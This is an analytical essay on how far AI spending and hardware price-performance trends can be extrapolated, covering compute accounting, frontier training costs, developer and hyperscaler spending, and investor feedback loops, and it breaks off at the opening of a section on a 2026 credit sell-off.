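# How far AI spending trends can be extrapolated, compared with technology cost laws

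## Spending trends and unit-cost trends as the two parts of compute growth

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models requires very large numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. A model's compute is the total number of these operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Models that use more compute have so far performed better, so many forecasts of AI progress begin with a forecast of compute.

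Compute grows because companies spend more each year and because each dollar buys more computation than it did the year before. Investors and managers decide how much to spend. People usually credit the falling cost of computation to engineering, and often tie it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every one to two years. A forecast that extends the growth of AI compute into the 2030s extends both trends, though they may not last equally long. Older technologies offer some evidence about how long each might last, since chips, computing, solar panels and memory have long cost records, and railways, electricity and optical fiber each went through an investment boom.

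### Dollars times computation per dollar

The accounting starts from an identity, which holds by definition:

compute bought in a year = dollars spent × computation per dollar

Because the right-hand side is a product, the yearly growth factors multiply. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on 100 units of compute this year. Next year it spends $3 billion and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much, so it gets 420 units, a 4.2-fold increase. If it had raised its spending by only 5 percent, about as fast as an economy might grow before adjusting for inflation, its compute would have grown by a factor of 1.05 × 1.4, or roughly 1.5. Compute doubles in just under six months at the first rate and in almost 22 months at the second.

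Because the logarithms of the factors add, they give a fair way to divide the growth between spending and computation per dollar. In the fast case, spending accounts for 77 percent of the growth and computation per dollar for 23 percent. Epoch AI uses logarithms in the same way to split the growth of training compute into its sources. The invented numbers are plausible. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs and 1.49-fold in chip performance per dollar. Their product is close to the 5-fold growth in training compute reported on the same page, although the series cover different years.

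The usual measure of computation per dollar is price-performance, the computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Multiplying price-performance by dollars spent gives capacity, and total compute also depends on how long the hardware runs and what share of its peak speed it reaches. A system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, assumes that developers get 40 percent of that peak over a training run of three and a half months, which gives around 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If running time and the share of peak speed stay the same, compute grows as fast as capacity. In practice, training runs have also grown longer. A longer run uses more chip-hours, so a budget that counts chips by the hour records it as higher spending.

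Some sources express the second factor, price-performance, as a falling cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses an estimate that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year at a fixed level of performance. This is equivalent to a 1.43-fold annual gain in price-performance, since a dollar buys 1/0.7 times as much. The paper then divides this gain out of the fall in the price of AI results to estimate how much algorithmic improvements contributed. The identity leaves algorithms out because it counts operations, regardless of what a developer achieves with them.

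### Whose dollars, and cost versus price

"AI spending" can mean several things. The frontier training budget is what leading developers spend on computation to train their most capable models. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent such assets. Adding Amazon's capex to Anthropic's rental bills can therefore count the same chip twice, once when Amazon buys it and again as Anthropic rents it over several years.

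Chips are also only part of a data center's cost. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $28,000 in 2024, while Nesov puts it at around $45,000 including the chip's share of servers, networking, buildings and power. A price-performance series based on chip prices can therefore diverge from one based on the cost of the whole site, for instance if chips improve quickly and construction gets no cheaper.

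Unit cost is what a producer spends to make one unit of a technology's output, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or a unit of computation. Unit price is what a buyer pays for that unit. The price includes the seller's margin, and it rises in a shortage and falls in a glut.

Suppose a unit of computation costs $20 to make and sells for $50, and engineers then cut the cost to $14. If chips are scarce, the seller can keep charging $50, and buyers see no improvement. If a glut later drives the price down to cost, buyers get 3.6 times as much computation per dollar, with a factor of only 1.4 coming from engineering and the other factor of 2.5 from the lost margin. Prices can also rise while costs fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that the hourly rent of AI chips rose about 30 percent during 2026, while better chips kept arriving.

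Published price-performance figures for AI chips mostly reflect prices rather than production costs. Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. For Nvidia's chips, that amount includes Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is closer to cost. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's could therefore raise average performance per dollar without any new engineering.

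One way to avoid this problem is to leave out dollars. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supporting document for a widely read AI scenario, splits the growth of the world's AI compute into chip efficiency, which grows 1.35-fold a year, and the chip area that factories produce, which grows 1.65-fold. Together they give growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Profit margins don't affect this split, but it also leaves out investors, so it can't be used to examine what happens when they stop paying. The dollar version is better for that, but it is an accounting identity and does not establish that spending and unit cost move independently.

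### Yearly purchases and the installed stock

Annual chip purchases are a flow, while the working chips that developers use to train and run models are a stock. When purchases stop growing, the stock still grows, because each year's chips add to those already in place.

In the following invented case, annual spending triples twice and then stays at 9 units. Chips work for five years and are then retired. In the third column, a dollar always buys the same amount of computation, and in the fourth, it buys 1.4 times as much each year as the year before.

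| Year | Dollars spent | Stock, constant computation per dollar | Stock, computation per dollar rising 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 22 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 31 | 82.1 |
| 6 | 9 | 39 | 129.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 45 | 193.1 |
| 8 | 9 | 45 | 270.3 |

Even with no technical progress, the compute stock grows 3.5-fold after spending goes flat, and levels off only when retirements catch up with purchases. With progress, it never levels off, but its annual growth slows from 4.4-fold in year 3 to 2.1-fold in year 4, then more gradually to 1.4-fold, the rate at which price-performance improves. A slowdown in spending therefore affects the stock gradually. Epoch AI similarly argues that flat capex in the real industry could still increase the world's supply of AI compute for years.

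The five-year life is a guess from the middle of the three-to-six-year range that Epoch AI considers typical for Nvidia's AI chips. Old chips also come to supply a smaller share of compute before they fail. Epoch AI finds that when the stock grows about 2.3-fold a year, as Nvidia's did, older generations tend to supply less than half of the total around four years after their introduction. Because chips are short-lived, owners must keep buying them just to maintain capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that this frequent reinvestment makes data centers add much less to net income than to gross income. A boom in short-lived equipment also leaves less behind than one in tracks or tunnels. If the developers in the table stopped buying chips after year 8, they would have no working ones five years later.

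The compute a developer can use also differs from total chip purchases for two reasons. First, chips take time to install. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Second, each developer has only a share of the total. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the operating chips at that time, so its compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if it rents a larger share.

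### Why the two parts might extrapolate differently

AI spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely, because the money for chips comes out of yearly economic output. Its share of output cannot pass 100 percent and in practice would stop rising far sooner. AI capex in 2026 is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 percent of world output. If capex tripled every year from there while world output grew 5 percent a year, it would reach two-thirds of world output after four years and exceed all of it in the fifth. Total capex is growing more slowly than that, so it would take longer to reach the limit.

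Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made this argument when the largest AI experiment cost about $10 million. Carey took 1 percent of US GDP, then about $200 billion, as the most the US government could spend on a single experiment, since the Manhattan Project had peaked near that share. Once spending reached that limit, compute growth would slow to the pace of Moore's law. Cheaper hardware can delay the slowdown only for a while. *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that the compute trend of the time would become unsustainable within the decade even if computation per dollar doubled every two years.

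Unit costs don't face this kind of limit. They can halve many times before they reach a physical limit, and the minimum energy an operation requires is far below what current chips use.

Bad news may also affect spending more than it affects unit costs. A board can cut next quarter's orders after one disappointing set of results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may reduce their investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue, and training compute would then grow much more slowly than it has. The knowledge of how to make existing chips is harder to lose, because when a chip company fails, its engineers find other jobs and rivals can buy its patents and machines.

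These considerations suggest the hypothesis that when AI spending stops growing, or falls in a bust (a sharp drop in asset prices and investment after a boom), price-performance keeps improving at roughly its old rate, and compute growth slows toward that rate rather than stopping. Forecasters already rely on this assumption. In Nesov's forecast, compute growth drops from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold once funding levels off, so repeating six years of progress would take 22 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's projection of slower spending growth and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. In its model, better algorithms also come from experiments that need compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. With the projected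 slowdown, agents that can complete month-long tasks half of the time arrive about four years later than they would without it. The delay would be longer if price-performance growth slowed too.

That is the hypothesis's first weak point, because falling unit costs also depend on investment. Chip companies pay for research out of revenue, and each new generation of chips has required more research. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* objected that if spending on chips levels off, research budgets will too, and gains in hardware efficiency could drop to near zero. Nesov replied that the price-performance trend had survived for decades although nobody could say in advance what would sustain it, and that compute spending would probably keep growing somewhat. Another participant thought that mobile phone sales might fund enough chip research without AI. None of them had evidence that settles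 the point. In the toy example, if the yearly gain in price-performance fell from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold when spending growth slowed to 5 percent, compute would grow only 1.26-fold a year and take three years to double.

The second weak point is the gap between price and cost. Even if engineers keep lowering costs at a steady rate, prices may not follow, because sellers can widen their margins during a spending boom. A slump may squeeze those margins again and make computation per dollar jump. Such a jump happens only once, because a margin can shrink only to zero, while a steady fall in unit cost compounds. Nesov estimated in the same discussion that avoidable chip margins made up at most 60 percent of the cost of a training system, and that removing them would save about 2.8 years out of the 22. Fitting a trend to prices over a few years in which margins were changing can mislead a forecaster,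 since widening margins hide engineering progress and narrowing margins can be mistaken for it.

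## Frontier AI budgets and data-center spending, 2012 to 2026

The cost of a leading AI training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic have risen three- to fourfold a year. Capex at the largest cloud companies has grown more slowly, at about 1.7-fold a year, though it is forecast to double in 2026. The choice of which series to extend matters because four more years of growth at 3.5-fold a year would multiply spending by 150, while four more at 1.7-fold would multiply it by about eight.

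### The cost of one training run

OpenAI made the first widely cited measurement of the trend, in operations rather than dollars. Its *AI and Compute* (2018; CSET's later report has the same title) estimated the compute used by well-known models since 2012. It found that compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than 11-fold a year, for a total increase of 300,000-fold. Developers could afford this growth because spending started very low. Researchers in 2012 trained on one or two graphics chips, and they could move to dozens and then hundreds before they needed a large budget.

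*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of each model's final training run by adding the cost of electricity to the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. It puts GPT-4 at about $40 million. The cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval of roughly two to three. If that growth continued, the largest runs would pass $1 billion in 2027.

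Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. It estimates that training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, but publishes no interval for that figure. The cost estimate is above Cottier and colleagues' range, perhaps because the newer series starts later and covers only language models. Over five years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies cost by 80 and 3.5-fold growth multiplies it by 525, so any extrapolation depends heavily on the period chosen.

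The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in 2025. If the chips reached 40 percent of their peak speed, the run took the equivalent of about 350 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At $2 an hour, close to rental prices at the time, it would have cost about $700 million. More recent runs may be larger, but developers reveal little about them, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The trend in training cost is therefore based mostly on models that are now well over a year old.

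### More hardware, better hardware and longer runs

The runs grew because developers used more chips at once, used better chips and ran them for longer. The yearly factors give a rough split. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost 3.5-fold, each dollar must buy about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the growth in cost, and higher spending on the chips running at any one time accounts for the remaining 2.5. In logarithms, that higher spending accounts for 57 percent of the growth in compute, better hardware per dollar for 22 percent and longer runs for 21 percent.

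Growth in computing power splits differently when hardware is counted in chips rather than dollars, because a new chip usually costs more than the one it replaces. According to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of an Epoch AI study, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their number of chips grew only 1.6-fold. The other factor of nearly 1.6 came from faster chips. Much of the growth in hardware spending therefore went to more expensive chips.

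Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models released since 2020 grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time for 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it was released.

Runs can't lengthen indefinitely, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date and has to choose its hardware and methods at the start. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run that lasts *L* years has an effective compute proportional to

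*L* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>

The first term increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse technology. Their product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median estimates are threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold yearly progress in hardware price-performance, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, as Epoch AI reports. If frontier runs keep lengthening at the current rate, they will reach this length around May 2027.

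That date is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The pace of algorithmic progress matters most. The best length for a training run would be under six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year, and about a year if they improved only twofold. The assumption that a developer settles everything at the start is also too strict. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips during a run, so it left growing budgets out of its main calculation.

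The slowdown in compute growth at that point would depend on how much of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to them, while the growth rates since 2020 imply 21 percent. If longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 a year, compute growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year without them. If they contribute a third of the logarithmic growth, it would fall to 2.9-fold. Developers could compensate with more chips, but to keep compute growing fivefold in the first case, they would have to increase spending on the hardware running at any one time about 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

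### What a developer spends on compute in a year

A developer's yearly compute bill covers far more than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, which is running finished models for users. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final runs. The roughly $700 million for Grok 4 would have been about 4 percent of OpenAI's 2025 compute bill. The frontier training budget lies between these two amounts, depending on how many experiments it includes.

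OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity in gigawatts over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity about tripled each year. But if OpenAI rounded these figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, its growth in 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

Power is only a proxy for computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts power into H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). OpenAI rarely reveals which chips it rents, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was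 selling shortly before. On this estimate, OpenAI's total grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, while its power grew 9.5-fold.

Spending provides a partly independent check on the compute estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI divides spending by rental prices at the time, adjusts for growth within the year, and estimates 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, though their error ranges overlap.

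OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.4-fold in 2025, much less than the 4.5-fold growth in its computing power. Annual spending covers twelve months of rent, while capacity is measured at the end of December and includes chips that arrived in November. Better chips also lowered the cost of each operation. For 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, somewhat more slowly than before.

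Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, from a lower base. Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, a reported $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The filing is better evidence than the press reports behind the earlier figures, but part of the latest rise reflects higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of that quarter's compute under short-term commitments. Such compute costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to a passage quoted in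 *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The share of the world's supply that these bills pay for depends on how many chips were running. The table compares each developer's estimated use at the end of 2025 with the two estimates of operating capacity given earlier, 16 million and 12 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

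| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |

Together the five used between 38 and 51 percent of the running total. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many out. The estimate for Anthropic is also weak because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's 2025 bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that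 cheaper chips or a large expansion late in the year could explain the gap.

The rest of the world's AI chips serve smaller developers, recommendation systems, models for biology and robotics, and companies that run freely downloadable models. A forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic therefore doesn't cover the whole industry.

### Capital expenditure by the cloud companies

Most of the chips that developers rent belong to a few large companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are publicly traded and report their capex every quarter, so this series requires less guesswork than the other two.

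Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' capital spending grew at a fairly steady 70 percent a year up to early 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives $140.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, within 1 percent of Epoch AI's February projection. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026.

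By October the forecasts were much higher. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That was 106 percent more than in 2025, which implies 2025 spending of about $465 billion. TrendForce also raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50 percent to 60 percent, which would bring spending to more than $1.5 trillion.

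TrendForce's total is not directly comparable with the others because it includes four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, as well as the five American ones. Even so, reaching $957 billion would require spending to rise steeply during the year. At the first-quarter rate in *The Epoch Brief*, spending over twelve months would be $624 billion. If spending had then kept rising by 11 percent a quarter, as it did between the last two reported quarters, the total for the year would have been about $735 billion. The remaining $220 billion or so would have to come from the Chinese companies and from faster growth after March. The doubling is a projection, because TrendForce published its forecast with more than two months of 2026 left, while the growth of 70 percent a year is based on completed quarters.

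Capex also covers more than purchases of computation. Axios points out that some of it pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. TrendForce expects AI server revenue of about $479 billion in 2026, equal to half of the nine companies' capex, though other customers buy such servers too. Higher prices for components, especially memory, and advance payments to suppliers also raise capex without adding computing power.

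Chip sales can be used to check how much computation the money buys. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This fits the spending data, because capex growth of 1.7-fold multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar is also about 2.5. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips could explain them.

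Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an older estimate of 3.3-fold growth. That estimate is consistent with the 2.5-fold figure because it describes the total stock of AI chips since 2022, including the surge of 2023, and a stock can grow faster than yearly purchases for some time after a surge.

### Why the three series diverge

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI outgrew the industry by taking a larger share of the chips installed. A developer can also grow by taking over existing capacity, which adds nothing to the world's supply. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site. Colossus 1 has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic was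 using at the end of 2025.

Growth of this kind has a limit. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20 percent of world compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

The series also differ in timing. A cloud company pays for a data center before a developer can rent it, and a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Such a site requires $38 billion of capex at the outset, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 cost about $49 billion to build and equip, roughly a tenth of what TrendForce's nine companies spent that year, but OpenAI pays for them gradually through its rent. Developers' bills can therefore keep rising for a year or two after capex levels off, as finished sites open. Anthropic has signed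 long-term commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that they extend over the next two decades, so adding them to one year's spending would greatly exaggerate it.

The cost of a single training run can grow at a different rate from a developer's annual compute spending, because the developer decides each year how much of its compute to use for training. OpenAI devoted a larger share of its compute to inference in 2025 than in 2024, which left a smaller share for research and training. Longer runs increase a single run's share of annual spending, because using the same chips for eight months instead of four doubles the rent.

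Two sources of growth in frontier training compute are thus temporary. Longer runs contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year, and a rising share of world compute has recently contributed about 1.33. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by both factors leaves 2.7-fold growth, close to the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of new chips. The match may be partly coincidence, because the factors come from different periods and partly from different companies. Still, it suggests that about two-fifths of the recent growth in frontier training compute, measured on a log scale, came from sources other than the industry's growing chip purchases.

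## How investor beliefs feed back into AI spending

Data centers are slow to build, so their owners must commit most of the money long before they know how much customers will pay for the output. Chip purchases therefore depend on what investors, lenders and managers expect AI to earn. Those purchases also affect how good the models become and how much they earn. This kind of feedback, in which investors' beliefs change the facts those beliefs are about, is called reflexivity.

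### Prophecies that change their own outcome

Sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gave the idea its best-known form. It defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In Merton's invented example, set in 1932, depositors at a sound bank believe a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. The growing lines frighten others into doing the same, and the bank fails. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't alter its orbit. Merton also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behavior so much that it fails to come true. A forecast of a chip shortage could have this effect if it persuaded enough companies to build factories.

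It is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether a belief caused it or only anticipated it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. If the outcome would have been the same, the belief only anticipated it. Biggs treats investment bubbles as a special case. Later investors' money pays early investors a high return, which attracts more investors. The belief in high returns comes true for a while, then proves false when the bubble collapses. The clearest example is a Ponzi scheme, in which the supposed investment produces nothing.

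In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros similarly argued that share prices help shape the earnings and creditworthiness they are supposed to reflect. In the 1960s, for example, conglomerates used their highly priced shares to buy companies with cheaper shares. This raised the conglomerates' earnings per share, which seemed to justify the high price. Easy credit can also raise the price of an asset, making it look like safer collateral for the next loan. In later essays, Soros described a bubble as a real trend combined with a misconception about it. He also thought that busts tend to be faster than booms, because falling prices force indebted owners to sell.

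Soros's version fits AI better than Merton's because it allows the initial belief to be partly right. AI chips do useful work, unlike the supposed investments of a Ponzi scheme.

### The AI loop in both directions

The feedback can start with a forecast that a larger training run will produce a much better model. Investors who believe it value the developer more highly, so it can raise more money by selling the same share of the company. Lenders and cloud companies also become more willing to accept its promises to pay. The developer spends the money on compute, which improves its models and lets it serve more customers. Revenue rises, the forecast appears correct, and investors pay for an even larger run. The forecast may have been right about what compute can do, but the number of people who believed it affected how soon it came true.

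The same steps can run in reverse. A weak quarter, higher interest rates or new limits on construction lead investors to expect less revenue. The developer's valuation falls, lenders ask for stricter terms, and the company orders less compute. Its next model arrives later or improves less, so some customers spend less or go elsewhere. The lower revenue then seems to confirm investors' lower expectations. Debt makes this downward cycle more dangerous because loan and lease payments stay the same when revenue falls.

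Smooth growth is poor evidence of stability, as a simple example shows. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion, each dollar of compute brings in $2 of revenue, and investors always fund compute worth half the revenue they expect next year. If they expect revenue to triple to $30 billion, they fund $15 billion of compute, and revenue reaches $30 billion. If they expect it to grow by half, they fund $7.5 billion, and revenue reaches $15 billion. If they expect a 20 percent fall, they fund $4 billion, and revenue drops to $8 billion. Every forecast comes true, so ten years of tripling would show only that investors had expected it each year.

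Now suppose each dollar of compute brings in $1.60 instead of $2, and investors expect each year's growth to repeat the last. They first expect revenue to triple, but it grows 2.4-fold. Over the next three years it grows 1.92-fold, 1.54-fold and 1.23-fold, and in the fifth year it shrinks. The one-fifth drop in what compute earns has turned growth into decline, though nothing else about the technology has changed.

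Real companies are less fragile than this, since customers don't stop using existing models when investors lose confidence. But small changes in growth matter a lot to a company that must order compute in advance. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide," according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). A business growing 10 percent a month is almost ten times as large after two years, while one growing 8 percent a month is just over six times as large.

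The record of the current boom is also short. Epoch AI estimated its growth rate for hyperscaler capex from twelve quarters of data, starting after the release of GPT-4. That period includes no downturn, so the data can't show how managers respond to one.

### Suppliers and lenders that finance their customers

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of the company. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. At their maximum, the two investments would pay for half of that purchase. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Forkast reports that the chipmaker AMD is committing up to $5 billion of equity alongside two gigawatts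 of its chips. Nvidia also rents computing from the cloud companies that buy its chips. The Stack's *Jensen Huang* puts Nvidia's long-term cloud agreements at $26 billion.

These stakes let a developer's valuation affect its suppliers' financial results. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. Such a gain raises reported profit but brings in no cash until Amazon sells the shares. PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest business counterparties, so a retreat by either would hurt both Anthropic's funding and its business.

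When chip suppliers invest in their customers, the resulting orders are a less reliable sign of what final customers want, even though the orders are real and the chips get built and used. False claims about internet traffic caused the same problem in the optical fiber boom.

Lenders are now part of this loop too, through loans secured on chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, describes a deal in which a specially created company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The company can borrow $34.5 billion, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and principal, and if they stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

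The largest portion of the debt with Broadcom's support, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders without support are also last in line for repayment. Even the full 2.75-point difference would add only $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's recent annual rate of compute spending. Higher interest rates alone would hardly slow the company, but losing access to loans would be a serious problem.

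Chips are also worth least as collateral when borrowers are most likely to default. If Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, other developers would want fewer chips too. The lenders would have to sell the chips in an oversupplied market, while Broadcom's own sales were probably falling.

### When capex exceeds operating cash flow

The hyperscalers paid for the early part of the boom largely from the cash their businesses generated, but their capex is growing faster than that cash. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 percent. On those trends, combined capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it then. Alphabet would follow in early 2027,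 Meta later that year and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

The need for other funding would grow quickly once capex passed cash flow. If both were $100 billion at that point and each kept growing at its earlier rate, a year later capex would be $170 billion and cash flow $123 billion. The companies would have to cover 28 percent of their capex from savings, borrowing or new shares, and 48 percent after two years.

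Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of past trends and does not model the extra cash that AI investments might bring in. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) objects mainly to that omission, citing Microsoft's AI business, which had reached $37 billion a year and was growing 123 percent. If enough of that revenue turned into cash, the lines might cross later or never. All five companies also remained profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its life, while the payment reduces cash flow at once.

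Capex can quickly use up a company's spare cash. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose 30 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling equity, as The Decoder reports.

The rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P's models generally assume that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will moderate from 2028 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). Lenders who rely on these ratings are therefore lending partly on a forecast of AI revenue two years ahead.

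### The autumn 2026 sell-off and Anthropic's offering

Credit conditions worsened before share prices fell sharply. Dong Jing (董静) relays reporting by The Information in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that the last four high-yield bond sales for data centers all needed a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. One issuer was building for Meta, whose strong credit had previously reassured buyers. Still, no company had yet withdrawn a major deal.

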